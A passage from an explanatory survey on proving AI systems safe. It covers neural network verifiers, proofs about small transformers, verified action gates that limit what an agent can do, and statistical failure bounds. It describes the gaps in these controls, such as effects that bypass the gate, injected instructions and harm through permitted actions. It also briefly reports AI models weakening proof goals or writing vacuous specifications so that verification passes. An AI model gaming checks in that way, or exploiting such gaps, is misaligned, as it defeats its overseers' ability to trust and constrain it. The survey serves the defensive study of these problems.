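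Melo and colleagues also want every system to be guaranteed to stop. A simple neural network always stops, because it performs a fixed number of additions and multiplications. If its input has L bits, a checker could run the judge on all 2^L possible inputs, so the question is decidable, although 1,000 bits would require about 10^301 runs. An agent, however, calls the model in a loop, and nothing guarantees that the loop ends. Melo and colleagues suggest a step counter that eventually forces the agent into a final state.

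They claim that a guarantee of stopping makes other properties decidable too, but this is only true if the inputs are also limited. For example, a program could read a number n, run T for n steps, and print 1 if T has stopped by then and 0 if it hasn't. This program stops for every n, but deciding whether it ever prints 1 means deciding whether T halts. The refund agent would therefore need a maximum length for everything it reads as well as a maximum number of steps, both of which are easy to impose.

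Melo and colleagues also offer an easier option that doesn't require verifying the network. The judge checks each output while the system is running, and a safe default replaces any output it rejects. The combined system then meets the judge's standard whatever the network does, much as the refund cap holds whatever the model does. They acknowledge that all of the difficulty then lies in building the judge. A program that could reliably tell good medical advice from bad, for example, would need much of a doctor's knowledge.

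### An incompleteness result and a completeness theorem

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, argues that verification has an information limit that would remain even with unlimited computing power. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity, and the record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity. Hasan encodes an interaction with an AI (the input, the output and the policy) as a string x. The theorem is that, for any fixed set of sound axioms and any large enough n, the axioms cannot prove any statement of the form "x complies with the policy and has complexity above n".

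To see why, suppose such proofs existed for arbitrarily large n. A program could go through all possible proofs in order, stop at the first one of this form, and print the x it mentions. The program needs only the axioms, the search procedure and n, which takes about log n digits to write down. For large n the program is much shorter than n, yet it prints a string whose complexity is supposedly above n, which is a contradiction.

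Hasan's conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant interactions above a given complexity does not follow. The combined statement, that an interaction is compliant and exceeds that complexity, has no proof because the part about complexity cannot be proved, a limit that Gregory Chaitin had established by 1974. Compliance alone may be easy to prove. Suppose the policy is that no refund exceeds $50, and an interaction consists of a very long random message and a $20 refund. The interaction's complexity can be arbitrarily high, but proving compliance still only requires reading the refund amount and comparing it with $50. The same is true of any policy that a program can check case by case, because a record of the check is a proof.

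As a way out, the paper proposes that each output carry a certificate, a proof that the output complies with the policy for its input. This is a good idea, and proof-carrying code already applies it to software. But it wouldn't avoid the limit that Hasan describes, because a certificate is itself a proof from some set of axioms, and an interaction that those axioms can't certify would have no certificate. Rice's theorem is a better reason to use certificates, because checking one output for one input doesn't require a method that works for every program.

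Omohundro, who proposed provably safe systems with Tegmark, argues from Gödel's completeness theorem that any safety property that holds for a system has a formal proof. If he is right, the remaining work is to find the proof.

Gödel's completeness theorem, a different result from his more famous incompleteness theorem, concerns first-order logic, the standard language for mathematical axioms. It guarantees a proof of any statement that is true in every situation the axioms describe. A statement that is true only in the intended situation may have no proof. Suppose the axioms for a water plant give the flow of the pumps and the strength of the tank but leave out a relief valve that keeps the real tank from ever bursting. The axioms also describe a plant without a valve, whose tank does burst, so they can't be used to prove that the tank is safe. Engineers can add an axiom about the valve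 and obtain the proof, but they have to inspect the plant to know that the new axiom is true.

Adding axioms doesn't always solve the problem. If some fixed list of true axioms could prove every true statement of the form "T never stops", a machine could decide the halting problem, which is impossible. It would run T while searching for such a proof, and eventually either T would stop or the search would find a proof. So for any fixed list of true axioms, there is a program T that never stops although the axioms can't prove it. A refund program that overpays only after this T has stopped is safe, but it can't be proved safe from those axioms.

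The part of Omohundro's argument that still holds is that nobody would build that refund program on purpose. He also points out that complex systems are very unlikely to be safe by accident. If a system is safe for a reason its designers understand, they can usually write the reason down and turn it into a proof. A finite machine that runs for a limited time on limited inputs has only finitely many possible runs, so every true statement about its outputs has a proof, though the proof may be astronomically long. For neural networks, the practical question is therefore how short the proof can be.

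### How a verifier works through a network

Each neuron in a neural network multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers, adds up the results and applies a simple function. The most common function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. A verifier takes a range of inputs and calculates, layer by layer, what outputs the network could produce from them.

One example is a tiny network that adjusts a pump. Its input x, between −1 and 1, is the pressure's deviation from the target. One neuron computes ReLU(x), the other computes ReLU(−x), and the output y, the change in pump speed, is their sum. The engineers want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5.

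The simplest method keeps a separate range for each neuron. Both neurons lie between 0 and 1, so the method only shows that y lies between 0 and 2, and the proof fails even though the property is true. The two neurons can never both be large, because they depend on the same x, but the method does not take this into account.

A better method keeps track of x by bounding each ReLU with a straight line. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is never above (x + 1)/2, the line joining the two ends of its graph. Likewise, ReLU(−x) is never above (1 − x)/2. When the verifier adds the two bounds, x cancels out and leaves y ≤ 1, which proves the property.

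In larger networks the gaps between the lines and the true functions add up, so the bounds may again be too loose. The verifier then splits the problem into cases. In this example it could treat x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0 separately. In each case one neuron is zero and the other is at most 1, so again y ≤ 1. Splitting always works eventually for ReLU networks, but each neuron can double the number of cases, so 300 neurons could mean 2^300, or about 10^90, cases.

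### Why the worst case is hard

In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues presented Reluplex, a verifier they tested on 45 small networks, each with 300 neurons, that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Some checks took seconds and others took days or never finished, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A claimed counterexample is therefore quick to check, but a method that settled every case quickly would also quickly solve thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

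One of those problems is 3-SAT, which is to decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause in a list, where a typical clause is "a or b or not c". A network can represent the problem by using 1 for true and 0 for false. For this clause, a neuron computes ReLU(1 − (a + b + (1 − c))), which is 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. A few more neurons detect inputs that are neither 0 nor 1. If a verifier proves that no valid input makes every clause hold, it has also proved that the clauses have no solution. The competition uses networks of this kind to test the verifiers, because the organisers know the right answers in advance.

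Some lower bounds relied on a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed for 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. Because the translation from 3-SAT to networks uses only a few neurons per variable and clause, the hypothesis implied that verification time would, in the worst case, grow exponentially with the number of neurons. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), so lower bounds that assumed it are no longer supported. Verification is still NP-complete, because the translation never depended on the hypothesis. It is still unknown whether NP-complete problems have fast methods, a question known as P versus NP.

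### What verifiers can handle now

NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, and verifiers do much better on many practical ones. In the 2026 competition, the best of 13 tools settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Some of the original aircraft checks ran for days, but the organisers now allow 116 seconds for each of those checks.

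The largest network in the competition, an image classifier, had 138 million parameters (the adjustable numbers set during training), but size alone is misleading because architecture also affects how hard a network is to verify. The competition's vision transformers, which share their basic architecture with language models, had about 70,000 parameters. Transformers multiply pairs of quantities that both depend on the input, and these products are harder to bound than a ReLU.

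The one language benchmark consists of two classifiers with about 4,000 parameters each. One recognises when a user asks whether a chatbot is human, and the other deals with medical questions. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers. The verifier takes the smallest box that contains the lists for a sentence and a set of its paraphrases, and tries to prove that the classifier gives every point in the box the same label. The proof doesn't cover the larger model that produces the numbers, and the guarantee doesn't apply to any wording that this model places outside the box.

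Most of the image benchmarks likewise test "local robustness", meaning that the label stays the same under small changes to one particular image. Networks that are easy to verify in this sense tend to be less accurate. One group of six benchmark networks, trained with verification in mind, classifies small photographs. When each pixel may change by up to 8 of its 255 brightness levels, the standard-sized version gets 57 per cent of unaltered images right, and the verifier can guarantee the right answer under any such change for 35 per cent. When the allowed change is only 2 levels, the figures are 84 and 66 per cent. Across all six networks, about 5 per cent of the checks were still undecided after 1,000 seconds each.

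The verifiers also make mistakes. Several tools gave wrong or unsupported answers, 94 of them from the tool that finished fourth and one from the winner. This count can miss errors, because a false claim of proof is detected only if another tool finds a valid counterexample or the organisers know the answer. Verifiers also usually assume exact arithmetic, whereas real networks use rounded numbers. Relying on a proof therefore means trusting the verifier, unless it produces a certificate that a much simpler program can check. Ladner and colleagues list such certificates as a longer-term goal for the competition. They would be particularly useful now that AI can write verifiers. The runner-up, Vibecheck, was largely written by Anthropic's Claude over two months, and it solved 3,108 problems without a recorded error.

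### Attempts on language models

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to real language models, although the models are old and small. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies the attention heads of GPT-2, a 2019 model whose smallest version has 124 million parameters. Attention heads determine which words in the input the model draws on. In just over 40 per cent of cases in the model's second layer, the paper certifies that a head keeps giving the most weight to the same word when the numbers representing the input words shift slightly.

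The shifts are very small. By Zhang and colleagues' calibration, a radius of 0.002 is about 7 per cent of the distance to the nearest different word, so a certified region of that size contains only one message that anybody could type, which is the original. For the refund agent, such a certificate would cover the customer's exact words and no rewording of them. Part of the calculation also depends on an error estimate from samples, which Zhang and colleagues double for safety. They describe the results as sound and found no counterexamples when they searched 450 cases, but a sampled estimate with a safety factor is weaker than a proof.

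Larger regions bring a different problem, because the property that people want to prove may be false. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) reports that replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's next-word prediction 21 per cent of the time, so no verifier could prove that those predictions are stable under such a change.

Ladner and Althoff mainly study simpler networks trained to stand in for parts of a language model so that people can interpret what it computes. They use a verifier to bound how far a stand-in can differ from the layer it represents. This works for single layers, but not yet for whole models. To cover a whole model, they plan to verify each block separately for inputs within a certain range, then show that every possible output of one block falls within the range verified for the next. These ranges are currently too small,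 by a factor of about five at one layer of GPT-2. Retraining a stand-in with verification in mind reduced the provable bound on its difference from the original layer by about 90 per cent, which supports Melo and colleagues' view that it is better to build systems for proof than to verify whatever training produces.

### Proofs that use an understanding of the model

Bounds on local changes don't describe how a model behaves across all its inputs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to prove this broader kind of claim by first working out what the model does. They trained 151 very small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The simplest way to prove a model's accuracy is to run it on all 16.8 million possible inputs, which takes about 140 trillion operations and establishes an average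 accuracy of 99.9 per cent.

Inspection showed that the models attend much more strongly to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. A proof that uses this fact needs to check only sequences with at most three different numbers, because these include the worst cases for all the others. It takes about 34 million operations and guarantees 95 per cent accuracy. Proofs that rely more heavily on this explanation of how the models work take only about 2 million operations, but the best of them guarantees 70 per cent.

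The guarantee weakens because the explanation is incomplete, and a proof must allow for the worst possible behaviour of any part left unexplained. The worst-case error grows with depth. Suppose each layer of a model can double an existing error and adds a new one of up to 0.1. After 12 layers the worst-case error is about 410, even if the actual errors mostly cancel out. Gross and colleagues identify this build-up of unexplained noise as the main challenge for their method.

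Later work has extended the approach to other small mathematical tasks. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes a general procedure that avoids writing each proof by hand. It turns a crosscoder, a tool that describes the activity of many layers with one shared set of features, into a proof about the model's performance. The procedure still runs into the same compounding errors. For a small language model that writes children's stories, it gives informative bounds within a single layer, but the bound for the whole model is vacuous, meaning true but useless, like a guarantee that accuracy is at least zero.

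### What is there to prove?

Faster verifiers would solve only part of the problem, because a proof also needs a formal statement of what the network should do. Each of the successes above had one, such as "return the largest of four numbers" or "the label stays the same". For a general language model, there is usually no such statement of "safe".

The properties that people can formally state don't capture safety. A proof that the refund agent's decision never changes when a customer rewords a request would be useful, but an agent that refuses every request would also have this property. Some small changes in wording should alter the decision, such as changing "the parcel arrived" to "the parcel never arrived". A compact proof could in principle show that a language model predicts text well, but the text it learned from includes fraudsters' writing, which a good predictor would also predict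 well.

Limits on single outputs are easier to state, such as a rule that no output may request a refund of more than $2,000. There is little point in proving that the network obeys this rule, because a few lines of ordinary code can enforce it on the network's outputs. *Governable Individuals* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) makes a related point about robots that keep learning. It notes that the effects of an arbitrary program are undecidable in general, and recommends a restricted set of typed actions whose effects software can track.

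Proofs about a network are most useful for precise rules that compare several of its answers, since a filter that sees one output at a time can't enforce them. A retailer might require that, all else being equal, a customer with a larger documented loss never gets a smaller refund. The competition's newest specification format can express such comparisons, and current tools can handle a small network that reads a few numbers from a form. The language benchmark's designers suggest that verified networks could also screen the inputs to a larger model. For the larger model itself, people can still judge samples of its output and estimate how often it fails, but this gives at best a bound on the probability of failure.

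## Can the software that carries out an AI's actions be proved safe?

A language model on its own only produces text, so an ordinary program has to read that text and carry out any request in it, such as moving money or deleting a file. An action gate is a program that every action of an AI must pass before it takes effect. A gate may have a few thousand lines of code, whereas the model may have billions of parameters, so it is far easier to prove things about the gate. A proof about the gate limits what the AI can do even if nobody can prove anything about the AI.

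Without a gate, whether an agent follows policy depends entirely on the model. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) studies customer-service agents in test environments where the company's policy is only a document the model is supposed to follow. The tools accept any correctly formatted request. If the model cancels a booking that is non-refundable under the policy, the cancellation goes through and no tool reports an error.

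### Checking requests instead of programs

Rice's theorem shows that no method can always decide whether an arbitrary program has a given behaviour. McCann (2026) explains in *The Two Boundaries* why this limit does not apply to a gate. When a program requests a specific effect, such as a payment of $40 to a certain account, the gate compares the request with the rules. It never has to predict what the program will do. Because the request is a short piece of structured data, the comparison always finishes, however complicated the program is.

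McCann, whose company works on such systems, applies the theorem too broadly in one place by listing runtime monitors among the tools it rules out. The theorem does rule out a monitor that must predict the next action of an arbitrary program. But it doesn't apply to monitors that wait for the program to request an action, as McCann's own gate does.

McCann's main idea is to compare what a system can do with what its rules cover. A company that filters its agent's emails but not its web browser has left a capability without a rule. If the company also writes rules for a payment tool the agent doesn't have, those rules prevent nothing and may create a false sense of security. McCann would remove the program's ability to act directly. The program could only describe an effect, and a single gate would carry it out or refuse, so every capability would fall under the gate's rules. McCann accepts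 that the gate would enforce a bad policy as faithfully as a good one.

### Containment verification

*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) turns this idea into a theorem and applies it to an agent framework, the software that passes a model's choices on to its tools. The proof, written in Dafny, declares the AI as a procedure with no body. The verifier therefore has no information about the AI except the type of its output, which is one action from a fixed list, with arguments in a fixed format. It has to show that the framework is safe for every value of that type, so the proof holds whether the output comes from a helpful model, a hostile model or a random number generator.

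The argument compares the running code with a much simpler policy machine, which contains only what the policy needs. For the refund agent, the policy machine would hold one number, the day's total. When asked for x dollars, it could either pay x, if the total would stay within $2,000, or do nothing. The real code also has database records, log files and network connections. Engineers define when a state of the code matches a state of the policy machine, and when their events match. Here, the states match when the total in the database equals the machine's number, and the events match when both pay the same amount.

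The code is a refinement of the policy machine if three conditions hold:

- The two start in matching states.
- Whenever their states match and the code takes a step in response to an action, the policy machine can respond to the same action with a matching event and end in a matching state.
- Whenever the policy machine's step obeys the policy, the code's matching step obeys it too.

By Moon and Varshney's soundness theorem, if the policy machine obeys the policy under every sequence of actions and the code refines the policy machine, then the code obeys the policy at every step, whatever the AI does.

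The proof is by induction on the number of steps. In any run of the code, whatever actions the AI chooses, the states match at the start. If they match after n steps, then by the second condition the policy machine can take a step for the next action, after which the states match again. So the states match after any number of steps, and the policy machine has a run with the same actions. That run obeys the policy, because every run of the policy machine does, and by the third condition the code's run obeys it too. The proof also covers an AI that chooses at random, since its choices still form a sequence of actions.

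The theorem is easy to prove, but establishing its premises for real code is difficult. Using two separate descriptions helps because people can review a small policy machine much more reliably than a whole program.

Moon and Varshney established the premises for PocketFlow, a deliberately minimal framework for building complex agents. They modelled its interface as having four kinds of action, and proved that the agent reads files only inside its assigned folder, calls only the tools on an approved list, and stops after a set number of steps. The Dafny compiler then turned the verified source into Python. This demonstrates the approach on a small case, and frameworks with dozens of action types would need correspondingly longer proofs.

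AI models wrote the policy, the description of the code and the proof. A model that writes both a program's specification and its proof can easily produce a specification that only restates what the program does. Moon and Varshney therefore hid the code from the model while it wrote the safety property. They also ran automated checks, including one that removed the proof's contents and another that inserted a plausible error into the proof. Verification had to fail in both cases.

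These checks missed a serious problem. Moon and Varshney supplied a standard template for the policy, but for one of their two test agents it had no field for the agent's sensitive operation. In a comparison run, the model was given the code, identified the mismatch and left the nearest field empty. The policy then required every entry in an empty record to be acceptable, a requirement that any program meets. Dafny verified it and all the checks passed. Similarly, a proof that every payment in a log is within the cap would not limit payments if the code never wrote to the log.

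To connect the theorem to a real deployment, Moon and Varshney also assume what they call effect exclusivity, meaning that every effect the agent can have on the outside world passes through the gate. If the agent can also open a network connection from an ordinary Python script, the theorem doesn't apply to that connection. They recommend running the whole framework inside a sandbox to limit the damage from effects that bypass the gate.

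The theorem also makes interface design very important. A gate can enforce a precise limit on a refund action that takes an amount and an account, but a gate that offers a general command line has to accept or reject arbitrary programs, and its guarantee is only as good as its ability to judge them.

### Proving the refund cap

The refund agent's cap is simple enough to prove by hand. The short proof about the running total T showed that the gate's own record never exceeds $2,000. A retailer cares about the money that leaves the bank, so a full proof also needs P, the total the bank has paid on refunds approved that day. The proof must show that P ≤ T ≤ 2,000 at all times. This is an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and stays true after every step.

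At the start of the day, T and P are both 0, so the invariant holds. Suppose it holds when a request for x dollars arrives, where x is positive.

If x is more than 2,000 − T, the gate refuses. Neither T nor P changes, so the invariant still holds.

If x is at most 2,000 − T, the gate first adds x to T, so the new T is at most 2,000. Since P was at most the old T, P + x is at most the new T. The gate sends the payment only after updating T. P rises by x if the bank pays and stays the same if the payment fails, so P is still at most T in both cases.

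Every possible step therefore preserves the invariant, so by induction it holds after any sequence of requests, even from an agent that a fraudster has completely taken over.

The gate should update T before it sends a payment. If it sent the payment first, it could pay $100 with T at $1,900 and crash before recording this. After a restart, T would still be $1,900, so the gate would approve another $100, and the bank would have paid $2,100. Updating T first avoids this but makes the gate somewhat overcautious, because a failed payment of $300 still uses up $300 of the day's allowance.

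*Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) makes the same choice in a general system for limiting how often an agent may act. Its gate deducts from the agent's quota before it calls the tool, and a failed call still counts. The core of the gate is written in the Lean proof language, so the functions that check each request while the agent runs are the same ones the proofs cover. The proofs assume that the gate handles one call at a time. The refund gate needs this assumption too, so it would have to make each request wait for the previous one.

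Another possible gap is that the proof treats amounts as ordinary numbers, while computers often store them in a fixed number of bits. Suppose the gate counts in cents, tests whether T + x is at most 200,000, and uses 32-bit numbers, which wrap round to zero after 4,294,967,295. If T is 150,000 and the agent requests 4,294,900,000 cents, the sum wraps round to 82,704 and passes the test, so the gate pays out about $43 million. Testing whether x is at most 200,000 − T avoids the problem, because the invariant guarantees that T is never above 200,000, so the subtraction can't go below zero.

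A proof assistant makes it hard to overlook an arithmetic step that could fail. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (Ho, Fournet and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that translates Rust programs into Lean and treats every addition, subtraction and multiplication as a step that might fail. The proof is incomplete until someone has shown that none of these steps fails.

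A proof assistant can't check whether the claim matches what the retailer intended. The cap applies to each calendar day, so the agent could pay out $2,000 just before midnight and another $2,000 just after. A retailer who wants to limit losses in any 24-hour period needs a different invariant, and the gate would have to store the time of each payment to enforce it.

### Related methods and what each guarantees

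Several other methods also place a provable component between an AI and the world. They differ in the properties they maintain and the assumptions they make.

| Method | What it guarantees | What the guarantee assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Verified action gate | No action outside the policy takes effect | Every effect passes through the gate |
| Shield | The system stays within a safe region | An accurate model of how actions change the system |
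| Verified backup controller | The system can always still reach a safe state | An accurate model of the backup's abilities, and a monitor that switches in time |
| Information-flow control | Restricted data does not reach forbidden destinations | Correct labels, and a complete record of what each action reads and writes |
| Policy language checked at run time | Each action complies with the written rules | Rules that together express what their author wanted |

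Shields come from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. A shield checks each action the learner proposes and replaces it if it could lead to an unsafe state. Control barrier functions, which *Safe-SDL* proposes for automated laboratories, do a similar job for continuous quantities such as temperature. Engineers define a safety margin h, which is positive when the system is safe. A filter then changes the AI's command by the smallest amount needed to keep h from shrinking faster than a fixed proportion of its current value.

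Suppose a vessel must stay below 100°C and the AI controls how many degrees per minute the heater adds. The margin h is 100 minus the current temperature. The filter lets h shrink by at most 10 per cent of its current value per minute, so the heater may add at most 0.1 × h degrees per minute. If the AI requests 3 degrees per minute, the filter allows it at 60°C, where the limit is 4, but reduces it to the limit of 0.5 at 95°C. The limit falls to zero as the temperature approaches 100°C, so the vessel never exceeds 100°C.

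This guarantee depends on the accuracy of the model of the vessel. If the model leaves out a chemical reaction that adds one degree per minute, the temperature will pass 100°C even with the heater off. The mathematics also assumes continuous control. If the vessel is heating at the maximum permitted rate and the command stays unchanged for more than ten minutes, the temperature will again pass the limit. *Safe-SDL* acknowledges that its theory is continuous while laboratory equipment receives separate instructions. It proposes simulating and testing each operation before carrying it out.

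A verified backup controller allows the main controller to be arbitrarily complex, even a neural network. A monitor checks whether the backup could still bring the system to safety after the main controller's next action, and if not, it switches to the backup immediately. For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle needs 40 metres to stop if it can brake at 5 metres per second squared. Another second at the same speed would use up 20 metres, so the monitor permits this only if at least 60 metres are clear. By the same induction as for the refund cap, the car always has room to stop. Engineers have to verify only the monitor and the braking. On ice, where the brakes might manage only 2 metres per second squared, the stopping distance would be 100 metres and the guarantee would fail.

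The refund gate needs no such model because it controls the quantity it limits. This is a large part of why limits on payments, file access and network connections are much easier to prove than limits on physical outcomes.

Information-flow control is useful when steps that look harmless separately are dangerous in combination. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to read a confidential inventory and to upload a status report. If the agent copies the inventory into the report, uploading the report leaks the inventory. Tether, a system from Google DeepMind, gives each file a label such as "public" or "sensitive" and passes the label on with every copy. It therefore allows the upload command before the copy and refuses the same command afterwards, however many intermediate files the data passes through.

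Tether also partly addresses the problem of the general command line. It runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, records what the command actually does, and makes the changes permanent only if the policy allows all of them. It can't always track where data ends up, so it assumes the worst. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second file as containing the first file's data. As a result, it blocked 2.3 per cent of harmless runs on one set of programming tasks and 5.0 per cent on another.

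Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL in 2025 to deal with instructions that attackers hide in text the agent reads. According to *ConfGuard* (2026), CaMeL derives the plan from the user's trusted request alone and runs it in a restricted interpreter that tracks where each piece of data came from. The refund agent could then quote a customer's email in its reply, but a policy could forbid it to pay an account number taken from an email. Even with these restrictions, CaMeL solves 77 per cent of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that handle untrusted text.

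Policy languages such as AgentSpec (2025) let a company write its own rules, which a monitor checks while the agent runs. In *ActGov* (2026), a tool runs if and only if the monitor's verdict is "allowed". This guarantees that each action complies with the rules, but the rules together may not ensure the property their author wanted. For example, a rule that no refund may exceed $200 still allows any number of $200 refunds.

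To close this gap, the rules have to take account of earlier actions, and there must be proofs of what they imply about whole sequences of actions. Tether's policies are written in Lean for this reason. Policy writers can prove, for instance, that the agent never gets network access after it has read a sensitive file. Proving this kind of rule, like proving a spending cap, involves finding an invariant and showing that every permitted action preserves it.

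### What proofs now cost

Until recently, few organisations could afford such proofs. The classic example is seL4, an operating-system core. Its original 2009 proof took decades of expert labour and had about 200,000 lines, more than 20 for each line of code.

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, then showed how such a component could protect a larger system. In its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which began in 2012, engineers put seL4 and other verified software into vehicles that included an unmanned Boeing helicopter. Attackers who started with control of a non-critical part of the helicopter's computer could not reach the flight controls. Most of the helicopter's software had no proof, but the verified core kept the unverified parts separate, much as an action gate separates an AI from the tools it uses.

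Verifying software now takes much less labour. Ho and colleagues verified parts of SymCrypt, the library that provides encryption for Windows. Early in the project, one layer of one algorithm took them about six months. By September 2026, an AI agent could formalise, write and verify a whole additional algorithm in about a week, and human review took a few more days. They estimate the cost at a few dollars per line of Rust. At $3 a line, a gate of 300 lines would cost about $900, which most companies that let an agent handle money could afford.

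*An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) reports the full verification of a cryptographic library in 11.4 hours for $466.99, once people had supplied a precise description of what its functions should do and a set of trusted mathematical facts. Agents have also ported the core of CompCert, a verified C compiler, from one proof system to another. According to *CompCert4Lean* (2026), this took six weeks and involved 4,908 proof obligations. The original proof took six years, but the port started from theorems already known to be provable. Verified compilers are useful for action gates because the compiler that turns the gate into machine code otherwise has to be trusted without proof.

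Proofs have not become shorter. Ho and colleagues needed 237,000 lines of Lean to verify 16,700 lines of Rust, a ratio of about 14 to 1. *SafeJIT* (2026), which verifies a small engine for running programs, down to the engine's own machine code, needed 485,000 lines of Lean for 6,500 lines of C, about 75 to 1. The ratio was 45 to 1 for the engine's first version, and the proof grew fastest when the developers added features to speed up the engine. A gate that only checks a request and updates a total needs few such features, so its designers can keep it simple.

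The largest recent project is AlphaProof Code, which Google DeepMind presented on 10 November 2026. In four weeks, it verified the core cryptographic code of Signal, the messaging service whose protocol also protects WhatsApp. The proof covers the compiled program that a processor runs, whereas most earlier proofs of this type concerned the design of a protocol. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, the AI agents wrote about 1.2 million lines of Lean on the reasoning behind the protocol and another 5.3 million to show that the machine instructions carry it out correctly.

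People could not have read all this, and they didn't need to. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that Lean checked the proofs and human experts reviewed every specification. The experts also examined the 1 per cent of the code that the agents flagged. People still have to trust the specifications and the description of the processor, which Libnanews' *Signal* puts at about 26,000 lines, or 0.4 per cent of the total. As a test, the researchers put two old bugs back into a copy of the code, and in both cases the system proved that the faulty version was insecure.

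The proof covers only part of the Signal app and assumes that the lowest-level cryptographic operations are correct, so it doesn't show that Signal as a whole is secure. The Indian Express reports that the work built on earlier verification by the Signal Foundation. DeepMind has not disclosed the project's cost, according to Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto que llevaba años*, so the figures from Ho and colleagues are a better guide to cost.

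Even so, the proofs can find errors that tests might miss. Ho and colleagues found one in a function that compares two lists of numbers without revealing where they differ. The function shifted a value by 8 binary places instead of 16. It worked correctly for identical lists and for small differences, so a test that changed one number slightly would have passed. For larger differences it gave a wrong answer, which could have exposed information that depended on a secret.

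Most of the remaining human work is deciding what to prove. DeepMind's researchers, quoted by Tom's Hardware, said that "the majority of our effort went not into proofs but into specifications". Ho and colleagues report that models still add unjustified assumptions or weaken the goal to get a proof accepted, so people have to review the theorem statements carefully. Cryptographers can compare a specification with published standards, but companies rarely have anything comparable for what an agent may do. A refund gate may therefore cost little per line to verify, while agreeing on its policy takes a lot of work.

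Demand for such proofs is growing. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked leaders in industry, government and civil society what AI security needs most. Formal verification of security properties, whose stated purpose was to prevent specific dangerous actions by AI systems, ranked ninth in the resulting top ten.

### What a gate cannot enforce

A gate can enforce only conditions on the requested action, its arguments, the resulting event and the recorded state of the system. Moon and Varshney call such properties "boundary-enforceable". They include bans on many of the worst things an agent could do, such as unauthorised payments, deletion of data, connections to forbidden servers and tampering with the systems that monitor it. A gate cannot enforce truthfulness or bans on deception and manipulation.

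A gate can restrict who receives an email from the refund agent, how long it is and how many the agent sends per day. But whether an email misleads a customer depends on what its words mean, what the facts are and what the customer will conclude. Nobody knows how to write this as a precise condition on a string of characters. The gate could use another AI model to judge each email, but the guarantee would then be only as strong as that model's judgement.

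Harm through permitted actions is just as difficult. The gate cannot distinguish a $40 refund to a dishonest customer from one to an honest customer. A programming agent that is allowed to edit a file can put a subtly wrong calculation into it. Sistla and colleagues exclude such cases from Tether's guarantee because the actions break no rule about where data may go. In their view, no formal guardrail can prevent these harms without making the agent much less useful.

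Designers can make the gate block somewhat more improper actions by giving it more facts to check. The refund gate could require that the order exists, that the refund is no larger than the price paid, that the money goes back to the original card, and that the delivery company has recorded the parcel as lost. A customer's story alone could then no longer trigger a payment. *ConfGuard* applies the same idea to agents that help maintain industrial machines. It checks whether the values in a request are physically consistent with a calibrated model of the machine.

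Every added fact also adds to the trusted base. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues point out that if someone tampers with an address directory, a gate can follow its rules and still let a report go to the wrong person. Stricter rules also block some valid requests. If a thief takes a parcel from the doorstep, the delivery record will show that it arrived, so the gate will reject an honest claim unless an employee can step in.

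A gate can stop an action but can't make an agent act. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues therefore check separately whether the agent can still complete its task under a given policy, since a policy that blocks every email would count as safe even if the task required sending one. Ordinary software can repair some omissions, for example by passing any request that is still open after two days to an employee. But it can't ensure that the agent's decisions are fair or its explanations honest. For these, Moon and Varshney suggest statistical methods that put limits on how often the model's output goes wrong.

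## How low a risk can be supported when there is no full proof?

A gate can't help ensure that emails are honest or decisions are fair. In such cases, a limit on how often things go wrong is useful only if it is low enough for the harm at stake, and supporting a low limit takes a surprising amount of evidence.

### The rule of three

If n trials produce no failures, they support a bound of about 3/n on the failure rate at 95 per cent confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The bound is the failure rate p at which the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is 5 per cent, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

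Raising the confidence level from 95 to 99 per cent changes the 3 to 4.6, and raising it to 99.9 per cent changes it to 6.9, which slightly more than doubles the number of trials. Each tenfold reduction in the failure rate, however, takes ten times as many trials. Supporting a rate of one failure in a billion hours at 95 per cent confidence takes about 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

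In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long it would take to demonstrate very low failure rates by testing. Their example is a system allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this limit would run for about 10 billion hours, or 1.1 million years, on average before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait for a failure would still be 114 years.

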